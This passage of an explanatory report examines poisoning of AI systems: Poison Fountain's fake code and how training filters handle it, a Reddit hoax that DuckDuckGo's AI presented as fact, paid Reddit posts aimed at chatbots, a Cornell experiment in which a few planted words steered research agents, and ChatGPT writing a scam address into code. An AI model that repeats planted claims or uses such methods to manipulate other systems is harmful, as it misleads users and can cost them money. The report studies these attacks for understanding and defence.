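The code pipeline hardly distinguished Poison Fountain's output from real programs. Filtering also barely changed the share of audited code that was defective, which fell from 66.5 percent to 65.2 percent. StarCoder2's training code came from public repositories rather than Common Crawl, so the 93.6 percent figure applies only if someone uploads the poison to a site such as GitHub. A project called Slopinator automates these uploads, but the study did not measure how much poisoned code such sites already contain.

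FineWeb removes a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary English web pages, and C4 removes about the same share of each. Among ordinary pages that passed the language filter, 33.2 percent survived FineWeb and 46.8 percent survived C4. Poison Fountain's text seems to survive more often than unfiltered web pages largely because it is in English, while most of the web is not.

Nearly all the Poison Fountain text that FineWeb removes is caught by a rule that also discards much genuine technical documentation, which most of the poison imitates. FineWeb is therefore not removing the text because it is false. DCLM-baseline's low figure is not a sign of accuracy either, because that pipeline kept only 1.2 percent of a sample that FineWeb's developers had already selected as good.

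These filters check form because doing so takes little computation. A program can count symbols and repeated lines on billions of pages, or confirm that a piece of code follows the grammar of its programming language. It would need reliable knowledge of baseball to detect that the Fort Worth Astros don't exist. Code with two branches swapped is still grammatical, so detecting the error requires knowing what the programmer intended or running the code with a suitable test.

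Classifiers trained to recognise good writing have the same weakness. The one used for DCLM-baseline scored 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of ordinary English web pages. The poison's perplexity was also lower than that of real web text, so a filter that removes unpredictable writing would tend to keep it. Some Hacker News commenters had expected simple statistics to expose the poison, reasoning that generated text is less natural than human writing.

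The blogger's tarpit passed FineWeb's filters 69.1 percent of the time. Nepenthes and Iocaine do worse, although all three produce machine-made nonsense. The study attributes a tarpit's survival to the format of its pages rather than to whether the text makes sense. Iocaine's pages hold only titles, metadata and links, so FineWeb's extraction tool finds almost no article in them. Nepenthes imitates the word patterns of real prose, and almost all of its text passes the general quality rules, but each pipeline removes most of it at a different later step.

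### The 250-document argument

According to SC Media, Poison Fountain's founders drew on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can significantly impair a model. That research, Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment, does not support the campaign's plan, as a commenter in atomic128's thread pointed out. All 250 documents contained the same trigger followed by gibberish, so they all trained the model to do the same thing. Poison Fountain's documents contain different errors and have no common trigger.

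The poison is hard to trace because its errors vary, but this also makes each error hard for a model to learn. If a poisoned program gives the wrong radius for the Earth, the training data also contains many programs and textbooks that give the right one, and the next poisoned document does not reinforce the mistake because it contains a different one.

A better argument for the campaign is that its errors may share a pattern even though no single error recurs. Many of the samples reverse a condition or swap an operation, and a model trained on enough of them might become slightly more likely to do the same in new programs. Hillel and colleagues found it easier to make a model write insecure code than to make it repeat false claims, but their malicious ratings all promoted the same flaw. Nobody has tested whether training on scattered mistakes makes a model more error-prone.

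If they do, the effect would probably depend on the poison's share of the code, as in Halder and colleagues' work on general damage. Olmo 3's pretraining mix had about 407 billion tokens of code from GitHub, so a poison rate of 0.1 percent would take about 407 million tokens. Poison Fountain's typical code sample has 130 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, someone would have to get about 310,000 samples into the dataset. Common Crawl stored 14 of the project's documents in six months, and ten of them were code.

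The project can easily generate that much. Its supporters hope to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, or about 250 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token. But the amount served matters little if crawlers don't store it or developers don't select it for training.

Later training might also undo some of the harm. Commenters on Hacker News argued that recent progress in coding came mostly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for writing programs that work. A habit of reversing conditions would make programs fail their tests, so this training would tend to correct it. Another commenter replied that developers must keep training new base models on recent data, which gives poisoners another chance each time.

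No one has published an experiment that trained a model on Poison Fountain's output, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports no such experiment either. A direct test would train models on data that differs only in how much of the output it contains, then compare the number of mistakes in the programs they write. Until someone runs that test, there is no evidence that the project has damaged a model or could do so at a realistic scale.

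### Raising the cost of clean data

Some supporters think the campaign can succeed without damaging any model, because it would force companies to check their data more carefully and make training more expensive. When one commenter in atomic128's thread argued that companies would filter out the poison, another replied, "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve."

The reply has some merit, because strict filters do discard good material, as FineWeb's did with technical documentation. The researchers also tried to detect invented names in code by checking names against a list of real ones, but this method flagged 61.5 percent of genuine names as invented.

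But companies have easier options than checking every fact. They can avoid addresses that activists announce in public, as *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends. This would have excluded all three sources in the table of captures. They can also collect thousands of samples from the open feed and train a detector on them, much as Foerster and colleagues did with Nightshade. Blocking known addresses would not stop volunteers who pass on the feed from their own sites, and the developer's frequent new versions might evade a detector for a while.

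Any extra cost may also fall on universities and non-profits, which often depend on Common Crawl and public filters, while large companies can pay for data teams and licensed text. Another commenter asked whether poisoning would strengthen the few companies that already dominate AI. That would be a failure for someone who objects to those companies, but someone who considers all machine intelligence a threat might still count slowing the smaller developers as progress.

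Other supporters hope to gain time or weaken public trust in AI. A critic on Hacker News argued that developers would carry on anyway, with less stable and less safe models. One supporter replied that every period in which AI is worse leaves more time for real action against it. TechRadar warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

### Responses by late 2026

No leading AI company appears to have responded publicly to Poison Fountain. The silence could mean that existing filters are adequate or that the companies would rather not discuss their defences, so it is weak evidence of whether the filters work.

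Silvers's *Feeding the Crawlers* (2026), a talk to internet researchers in Vienna in July, presented an experiment in deliberately attracting bots and listed Nepenthes among its inspirations. Poison Fountain's feed was still running in August, when the CISPA team collected its samples.

Researchers could search for Poison Fountain's output in real training data for the first time if a new public dataset were built from the 2026 crawls. Common Crawl records the address and time of every capture, so researchers would know which pages to look for even though the text never repeats. Four of the 14 archived documents are text. If each had a 13 percent chance of passing FineWeb's filters, the chance that at least one would pass is about 43 percent.

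## False stories planted on Reddit as protest

Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai also want to undermine AI systems, but they write their own stories and post them publicly. Unlike Poison Fountain's output, these stories are so absurd that most human readers would immediately recognize them as jokes. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo presented one of these stories as fact, claiming that Vice President JD Vance had bitten President Donald Trump and that both men had died of rabies.

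### A forum of confident nonsense

The forum calls itself "the world's #1 source for Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!" Its members post instructions for growing a house by watering a brick and claims that blue whales are orange. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes posts claiming that the video game GTA VI has sold out until 2030 and that American regulators class vanilla soy lattes as three bean soup.

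Tom's Guide called the forum r/poisonai and reported 45,000 subscribers soon after the hoax, while AdNews called it r/poison in August and reported 46,000 followers. Both date it to January 2026 and link it to the rabies story, so they almost certainly mean the same forum. Neither figure shows how many people took part, because subscribing takes one click. Members wrote dozens of posts about Vance's death, but a handful of people could have written them all.

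The members use pseudonyms, and no reporter appears to have identified them. Tom's Guide describes them as an anti-AI group that wants to show how readily AI systems present false information as fact. Many subscribers may simply enjoy the joke.

### How the rabies story reached DuckDuckGo

The story began with Vance's supposed death. Members mourned him, and one shared a fake social media post in which Trump mourned him too. Others kept up the pretence in the comments, complaining that people had dismissed the death as a meme and that AI models called it satire. A later post extended the story to Trump. As AdNews quotes it, Vance had died on 5 June "aged 205", and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Trump that a bite from him would be safe, citing an article Kennedy had written in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet when he was 14.

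A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news in an article dated 7 June. The article, which Tom's Guide quotes, referred to "literature Kennedy produced during his youth" and left out the crayon and the colouring sheet, which had marked the story as a joke. The rewriting kept the false claim, much as machine rewriting kept most false brand claims in Graf and colleagues' tests.

Tom's Guide took WKNA49 for an official news channel. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, and Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026) describes a site posing as a local news outlet. Their account is more plausible, since a real station would be unlikely to report a president's death based on a post in a joke forum. It is unclear who ran the site or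 whether they knew the story was false. If software picked up the post automatically, an AI system used an article written by another AI system as evidence.

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist shows answers to questions above the ordinary search results. According to DuckDuckGo's help page, Search Assist draws every answer from web pages it finds and links to one or two of them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the false answer linked to the WKNA49 article and to an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who died of rabies.

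Tom's Guide states that the answer came from Reddit, but neither link led there. The fake news site may have been essential, because DuckDuckGo had only limited access to Reddit. In 2024, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that DuckDuckGo, Bing and other search engines no longer returned full results from Reddit after Google signed a deal with the company.

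One published screenshot shows the answer to "when did trump die of rabies", a question few people would ask unless they already knew the story. But AdNews reports that users also got the false answer when they asked whether the president was dead, which is a more ordinary question. Searches for "is Trump dead" rose sharply during an earlier false rumour in August 2025, according to PBS's *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue death unfolded on social media*.

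The search engine Brave repeated the claim about Vance. According to Antipov, its spokesperson told reporters that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth and that users should check sources themselves. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the answer and planned further updates, but did not explain publicly whether it had blocked the fake site, blocked the question or changed how it chooses sources.

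### The hot-dog test

Four months earlier, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, had planted a false story by himself. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission.

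Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line stating that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

Germain wanted to demonstrate a weakness, so he chose a harmless claim and then published what he had done. The forum's members wanted to make a similar point but had no plan for ending the joke. Germain's test also shows that one person can successfully plant a false story. He needed only one page, probably because no other page answered the question.

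### Telling search from training

The hot-dog test and the rabies answer were almost certainly cases of search-time manipulation, and the table sets out the evidence. Schneier's headline nevertheless describes the hot-dog test as poisoning of training data. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes the rabies answer to "poisoned training or input data."

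| Evidence | Expected if the claim came from a search | Rabies hoax | Hot-dog page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | 18 days at most | Less than 24 hours |
| Sources | The answer links to the planted page | It linked to the fake news article | Google's answers repeated the page's claims |
| Response to changes | The answer changes soon after the page or the search system does | It disappeared after DuckDuckGo's correction | Chatbots took the claim more seriously after an edit |
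| Search switched off | The model does not repeat the claim | No reported test | No reported test |

Speed is the strongest evidence in both cases, because a new model takes months to train and release. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI services used, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Those two came out in 2025, before the forum existed. If a claim has been online for years, speed can't show whether a model learned it in training or found it in a search, because the model may have done both.

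Links are weaker evidence, because an AI system can link to a page that doesn't support its answer, as DuckDuckGo's did with the ABC News report. A missing link also proves little, since a system may search without showing its sources.

When an answer disappears, we can tell whether the planted page caused it only if that page is the only thing that changed. DuckDuckGo intervened, and a company can block an answer even when the underlying model has learned the claim. Germain came closer to a proper experiment by changing one line on one page. The answers changed too, although he didn't report how many times he asked.

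The most direct test is to ask the model with search switched off. The question mustn't contain the claim, because a model may go along with a false assumption such as "when did Trump die". A researcher should also ask many times and compare the model with an older one from before the hoax. Newer models may differ for other reasons, so the comparison needs a control, a similar false claim that nobody has posted:

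effect of training = (planted claim, new model − old model) − (control claim, new model − old model)

Suppose the newer model repeats the planted claim in 12 percent of its answers and the older one in 4 percent, while the control claim rises from 3 to 5 percent. Training on the hoax would then account for about six points of the eight-point increase. Nobody appears to have run this test on either story.

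### How the posts could enter training data later

A story that misled a search engine in June could still become training data for a model released a year later, either directly from Reddit or from copies on other sites.

Reddit has asked most crawlers to stay away since 2024, and Common Crawl's crawler obeys such requests, so new posts should rarely reach datasets built from that archive. Companies with licensing deals have a more reliable supply. Google agreed to pay about $60 million a year for access to Reddit's posts, including for training its models, and OpenAI has an agreement too. When Google's deal was announced, people joked that Reddit's nonsense would poison Google's AI. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* describes how a Google AI answer later repeated an old joke by the user Fucksmith, who had recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. That answer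 also came from a search result, but it shows that licensed posts include jokes along with advice.

If a licensed feed names the forum each post came from, a developer could exclude r/poisonai with one rule. Developers may also choose forums by subject, as Olmo 3's did when they took Reddit material from academic forums. A rule about Reddit would not exclude the WKNA49 article. It would also miss copies of the story on other websites, which a crawler might collect without any sign of where they came from.

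Reddit votes offer little protection against planted stories. OpenAI built the dataset for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, treating the score as a sign of quality. In most forums, people who know better can vote a false claim down, but members of r/poisonai vote for the most convincing nonsense, so a developer who relied on scores would favour those posts. Croatian Wikipedia had a similar problem after the editors who might have objected left.

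The forum's moderators have no reason to delete the posts either, because the forum exists to host them. Reddit could intervene. A spokesperson told AdNews that the company uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour and that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day. The spokesperson also cited a policy against AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but as described, that policy may not cover a joke that a person wrote. The forum was still open two months after the hoax.

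Even if the rabies story gets into a training dataset, later news reports of what Trump and Vance did will contradict it, and most articles that mention the story call it false. A model trained on all this is more likely to describe the story as a hoax than to report the two deaths as fact. Germain's ranking had almost no competing sources until he revealed that it was fake. By the day Schneier wrote about the test, a reader had found that the chatbot Grok described Germain as a "self-proclaimed" champion and his article as deliberately fake.

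Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, thinks AI companies will tolerate some poisoned data because they still want Reddit's human-written text. He told AdNews that even false posts can teach a model grammar, vocabulary and jargon. If he is right, the forum members' protest posts are still useful for training.

### The argument for civil disobedience

Tanner and colleagues make the most developed case for protest poisoning in an article in Stuff, first published by The Conversation. They argue that AI companies operate with state approval in ways that affect people's privacy, copyright, work, education and safety. Philosophers have long accepted that people may break the law to oppose serious injustice that the law permits. If AI companies cause such injustice, and poisoners aim to prevent harms such as mass unemployment or damage to elections, poisoning could be justified.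 Tanner and colleagues quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

The argument needs separate support for the claims that AI companies are causing serious injustice and that poisoning is a reasonable way to oppose it. Rawls also thought protesters should normally try legal means first. Artists can point to ignored opt-outs and slow lawsuits. But r/poisonai has published no demand that a company or government could meet, so it is hard to tell what would count as success or when the protest should end.

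An older version of the argument treats people's data as bargaining power. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes research on data strikes, in which users withhold or delete their data. In one simulation, a film recommendation system lost half its accuracy when 30 percent of its users went on strike. Supporters can argue that people are entitled to bargain with the data they contribute. But the forum's subscribers make up far less than one percent of Reddit's users, and it drew attention by inventing an event that almost no other page described. Doing so gives the forum little bargaining power over a company's whole product.

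### Who bears the harm

A false search answer most directly misleads the people who asked the question. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw a Google AI summary were about half as likely to click on a result, and a quarter ended their browsing session there. Many users would therefore never open the source and notice that it was ridiculous.

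Protesters can reply that a president's death is easy to check and that the weakness existed before they used it. The company chose to present text from unknown websites as an answer. The AI Incident Database assigns responsibility similarly, listing DuckDuckGo as the deployer of the system and Trump, Vance, Kennedy and the public among those harmed. The protesters' reply works for stories about orange whales, but it would fail for a believable false claim about a medicine, because a patient could be hurt before anyone noticed, and exposing a company's carelessness would not justify that harm.

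The target also weakens the protest. Earlier in June, DuckDuckGo had launched a browser extension that offered search without AI, and Dellinger reports that the company had gained users who disliked Google's AI features. The forum embarrassed DuckDuckGo, a smaller company that let people turn AI features off. The forum's members probably didn't choose DuckDuckGo, because a person who posts a false story in public can't control which system will repeat it.

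If companies respond by trusting only large, established websites, genuine local news sites and personal blogs could become harder to find. Jezebel adds that political operatives could use the same method to spread more serious lies. The counterargument is that they could do so anyway, and that a harmless public failure gives companies a reason to fix the problem before that happens. DuckDuckGo promised updates, but it is unclear whether they would stop a more believable story.

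Reddit forums other than r/poisonai depend on people believing one another's accounts. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which a short passage in a single comment could make AI agents repeat spam, and asks whether volunteer moderators can keep protecting their communities from it. Each false post in those forums gives moderators more to check. False posts inside r/poisonai are much less of a problem, because subscribers expect them.

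A recent case shows why that consent matters. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for months on a debating forum with 3.8 million users. Forum members thought they were arguing with people, and Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". A protester who planted invented advice in a health forum would deceive people too, whatever the purpose.

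### Open jokes and hidden names

Rawls argues that civil disobedience must be public because it appeals to other citizens' sense of justice, and that protesters show respect for the law by accepting its penalties. The forum only partly fits this description. Its purpose is clear from its name and anyone can read the posts, but the members hide their identities and stay in character so that a search system will find no admission that the story is false.

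Supporters can answer that the secrecy is aimed at machines and that people know the story is false. This was true on Reddit, but not once the story appeared without its context on WKNA49 and DuckDuckGo, where ordinary readers saw it. Some philosophers reject Rawls's requirement altogether. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert and even offensive acts of resistance can be justified when the injustice is serious enough. Under that defence, the protesters need a stronger cause, since they can no longer rely on openness to show good faith.

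Germain's test avoids most of these objections. He used his own name and website, asked the real people involved and revealed the trick. An activist could do the same by planting a harmless claim, recording which systems repeat it and publishing a correction. An activist who only wants to warn the public would lose little this way, but the correction would defeat the purpose of one who wants models to stay unreliable.

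### Computer-damage law

Rawls's definition also requires that the act break the law, which a joke on Reddit probably does not. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer damage, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system, and a prosecutor could argue that this covers a corrupted model.

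False text on someone's own website is a poor fit for the offence of damaging a computer by sending something to it, because the AI company's crawler collects the text and the owner doesn't send it. A Reddit post does involve a transmission, but to Reddit's computers, where users have permission to post. The prosecutor would then have to treat a second company's decision to copy the post as part of the offence. Damage is also hard to show when a search system finds a page and summarises it, because the system is working as designed. The case would be stronger if a poisoned model needed retraining, which could easily cost more than $5,000, one of the thresholds at which the offence can become a felony.

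In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court read "damage" broadly, ruling that a union could have caused it by flooding a company with calls and emails until its systems could not cope. But the union sent its messages directly to the company, and the harm came from their volume. American prosecutors would also have to contend with the constitutional protection of speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

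The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits deliberate poisoning more closely. Section 3 applies to someone who knowingly commits an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless about doing so. Prosecutors need not prove that the person had a particular computer in mind or caused a minimum loss. The maximum sentence is ten years. Intent is easier to prove against someone who posts on a forum whose stated purpose is to poison AI than against someone who posts a single joke on a personal page.

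The uncertain part is whether the act is unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that accepting email does not mean consenting to messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a company that collects public web pages does not consent to text designed to corrupt its model. The defence would reply that Lennon sent his emails to the company, whereas an AI company's crawler collects the text itself. That reply is stronger if the website's operator had asked crawlers to stay away.

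Other laws could apply to particular falsehoods. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a knowingly false message intended to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Invented medical advice might qualify, but the rabies story almost certainly would not.

There is no public record of anyone being charged in either country for misleading an AI system with false text on their own page or a public forum. Prosecutors would have to identify pseudonymous posters, then show that particular posts changed a particular model. The second step would be very hard while developers keep their training data secret. In the rabies case, DuckDuckGo could trace the false answer to a page, but it announced a technical correction and no legal action.

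## Sellers and scammers who write for chatbots

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They believed that companies selling these products were posting there so that chatbots would repeat the posts as advice. A seller's post works only if readers mistake it for an ordinary customer's, whereas the members of r/poisonai wanted the public to discover that they had fooled an AI system.

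Peptides are short chains of amino acids that people inject to lose weight, build muscle or slow ageing. Some are established medicines, while others are grey-market compounds that may be unsafe. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) quotes Reddit moderators complaining that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer-engine optimisation. One moderator said teenagers were asking how to grow a few inches taller while vendors tried to sell them peptides. Reddit's own tools had not solved the problem, so the moderators confined discussion of height and peptides to weekly threads.

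The same forum's moderator later described a suspected case to 404 Media. Someone posing as an ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After other accounts commented, the poster added a link to the app, saying people "keep asking". The moderator thought bots had written some of the comments and deleted the thread.

Moderators can spot suspicious patterns, but they can't tell who paid for a post or whether the buyer hoped to reach chatbots or the forum's human readers. Companies' own advertising is better evidence that they sell this service. Koebler quotes a firm called RedRover, which offers "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts" to get its clients cited by AI.

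### The trade in chatbot recommendations

Answer-engine optimisation grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to make web pages rank higher in search results. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as writing clearer product pages. The covert methods were also in use before chatbots became popular shopping guides. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a service that automatically mentioned clients' products in Reddit conversations. AdExchanger (2026) reports that agencies that used to sell high rankings for Reddit threads now concentrate on AI answers.

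The suspected clients include makers of skincare products, food-scanning apps and body-scanning scales, and providers of weight-loss drugs, according to The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that lesser-known brands often behave worst. They also have the most to gain, because a chatbot can find many independent opinions about a famous brand but perhaps none about a new one.

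Posters try to sound like customers. The Verge described a case in which a user asked about a skin spray, and an account replied that it hadn't tried that one but liked a similar spray from another brand. The account had praised the second spray in several other threads. The Verge could not establish whether the brand, an agency or an automated program ran it. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* reports that some operators use accounts with long, ordinary posting histories, and some pay real people to post.

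Prices are hard to verify. An e-commerce blog, MyWifeQuitHerJob's *How Sellers Game Reddit to Control What AI Recommends*, puts the fee at $12,000 to $20,000 a month for an agency that runs 40 to 50 accounts per client. That would be $240 to $500 per account a month. There appears to be no reliable public figure for what a freelance poster earns.

Agencies measure success by repeatedly asking chatbots a fixed list of questions. *The Front Page*, a guide from the marketing agency Barbarian, lists the usual measures. Citation rate is how often answers link to a chosen source, and share of voice is the client's share of all brand mentions in the answers. If the answers mention competing brands 80 times and the client's brand 20 times, the client's share of voice is 20 percent. None of these measures shows whether anyone bought the product. The software company HubSpot sells a tool that tracks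 brand mentions for $50 a month, according to the newsletter AI at Work.

They also don't show whether the paid posts caused a change. Andrew Shotland, who runs a search marketing company, tested this by hiring a spam firm and acquiring a thousand fake accounts. According to Sitebulb's *Reddit Is No Longer Just a Nerd Forum* (2026), mentions in AI answers roughly tripled within weeks, then disappeared after the posting stopped. Shotland sells advice on this subject, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, the disappearance suggests the posts affected searches rather than a trained model.

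A client can also lose the benefit while still paying for posts. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), citing the tracking company Promptwatch, reports a sudden fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit in August. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from an average of 3.83 percent in the three weeks to 7 August to 0.52 percent in mid-August, according to the marketing blog Return On Now. The cause is unclear, and a change in how Promptwatch collects answers could explain part of the fall. Several analysts rank Reddit as the most cited site on the web, but even the higher figure is small because chatbots spread their citations over a huge number of sites.

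### Thirteen words in a search result

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Cornell researchers Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested how much one planted comment could affect a deep-research agent, an AI system that breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with sources. They found that searches on one topic kept returning the same few pages, including pages that anyone can write on, so running dozens of searches does not necessarily protect an agent from a single bad page.

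The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency, through three open systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the systems retrieved came from eight platforms that publish users' own material, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Reddit supplied more than half of those pages in every system. One YouTube video turned up in response to 11 questions comparing products.

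To avoid misleading real people, the team posted nothing online. Instead, its software intercepted each agent's search results. Whenever the user-written page retrieved most often for a topic appeared, the software added to that result about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. The agents normally received only a snippet of about 25 words from each page. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit result led Co-STORM to describe a nonexistent restaurant in Austin, Texas, as "highly recommended".

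The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| System | Agent retrieved the altered result | Report cited that page | Report named the invention | Named it when the agent had retrieved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

A seller cares most about how often the finished report names the product, which depends on two probabilities:

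P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named, if retrieved)

For STORM this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37 percent. The paper's summary gives 38 to 51 percent, but that range covers only cases where the agent had retrieved the altered text. Across all reports, the range was 22 to 37 percent.

Success also varied with the subject. When STORM retrieved the altered text, it always recommended an invented roadside-assistance service but never recommended an invented cryptocurrency investment. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to reject claims about an unknown cryptocurrency.

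The snippet test favours the attacker because it assumes that a search engine will display the planted sentence. A real Reddit thread may contain hundreds of comments, and the engine may display any of them. The team therefore also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The addition made up less than 4 percent of the text that the agents retrieved, but between 18 and 31 percent of all reports named the invention.

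After moderators reported real spam, the team tested 460 questions about supplements, most of them about compounds that American regulators have not approved. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports, or 10 percent. The rate was lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so the agent retrieved the altered page only 99 times.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer ones may judge sources better. The team couldn't test commercial systems without publishing false text. It found that user-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the sources Google's Gemini Deep Research cited, compared with 0.4 percent for OpenAI's equivalent. This suggests that a company can greatly reduce the exposure through its choice of sources.

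The researchers altered only what the agents retrieved at search time and did not change any model's training. The success of 13 words in a search result is therefore not evidence that 13 words in a training dataset would have any effect.

### Attempts to block planted recommendations

The simplest defence is to ignore user-written pages. When the Cornell team blocked all eight platforms in Co-STORM, the automated quality score of its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still see a drawback, because blocking removes genuine experience that the score may not measure. Someone struggling to cancel a subscription, for example, may get better help from former customers than from the company's website.

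The team also tried filtering out text with high perplexity, meaning text that is hard for a language model to predict. This catches gibberish, but the planted recommendations were slightly more predictable than genuine comments, so the filter would have removed genuine comments first. The researchers calculated that having a language model screen every user-written result would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, but they did not measure how many planted comments the screening would catch.

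Checking the finished report is no easier, because reports that named an invented product were otherwise genuine and closely resembled clean reports on the same question. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators face the same difficulty, because real people also recommend restaurants.

### A smartwatch that did not exist

China's state broadcaster demonstrated the trade on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer-rights programme. Wilkowski describes how an industry insider, at the broadcaster's request, used openly sold software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System to promote a fictional smartwatch, the Apollo-9. AI systems then recommended the watch. There were no genuine reviews to contradict the planted ones, just as there were none to contradict the hot-dog ranking that Thomas Germain invented.

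According to the broadcaster's English-language channel, CGTN (2026), one provider in the programme claimed that it could put a client's product among the top three results on almost any AI platform, and that it had served more than 200 clients in a year. These are sales claims, and the demonstration confirms only that the method worked for one invented product. In a hidden-camera recording quoted in TechRepublic's *China Probe*, the operator behind Liqing said, "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]."

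*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes companies publishing large numbers of promotional articles to influence what AI systems retrieve when they answer a question. Chinese media call this "AI poisoning", although the evidence points to manipulation of search results rather than training data. The China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu, a social network popular for shopping advice, began drawing up standards and taking action against the practice, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026). By August, Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) had described it as a danger to investors as well as shoppers.

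### The Solana theft

A fraudster may need only one person to follow a chatbot's advice. In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a program that would buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading site that uses the Solana network. ChatGPT's first attempts were harmless. When the trader insisted that the program work with pump.fun, ChatGPT added the address of a fraudulent programming interface, a service that other programs use. The code sent this service the trader's private key, the secret that controls the wallet. Within 30 minutes the thief had taken about $2,500.

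According to *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), the scam matched the trader's request so well because Pump.fun had no official interface for trading and the scammers' documentation promised one in nearly the same words as the request. Legitimate services required more programming and never asked for a private key.

The theft almost certainly resulted from a web search by ChatGPT, although several reports, including heise online's *ChatGPT*, treated it as a case of poisoned training data. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web. The scam's domain was also only about two months old. It was registered almost a year after October 2023, which OpenAI gives as the training cutoff for GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model at the time.

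### Scam addresses in generated code

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, open their study with the Solana theft, but they tested how often models write scam addresses into code without searching the web. From two industry lists of known scam sites, they found 28,570 pages that still worked. They had a language model read each page and write programming requests that might lead another model to it. They then gave about 265,000 of these requests to four models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and checked every web address in the resulting code with three scam-detection services.

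On average, 4.24 percent of the programs contained a malicious address. The researchers built every request from a known scam page, so this rate doesn't measure the risk in everyday programming. They also tested seven newer models on 1,377 requests that all four models had failed. The failure rate ranged from 12.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused many requests, to 47.3 percent for DeepSeek's V3.1. Chen and colleagues describe this as a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate of ordinary use.

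The researchers conclude that scam sites have contaminated the models' training data on a large scale, but some of their evidence has a simpler explanation. Before the final selection, all four models failed on 3,150 requests, 1,991 of which named a known scam address. A model could have copied the address from the request without having learned it in training.

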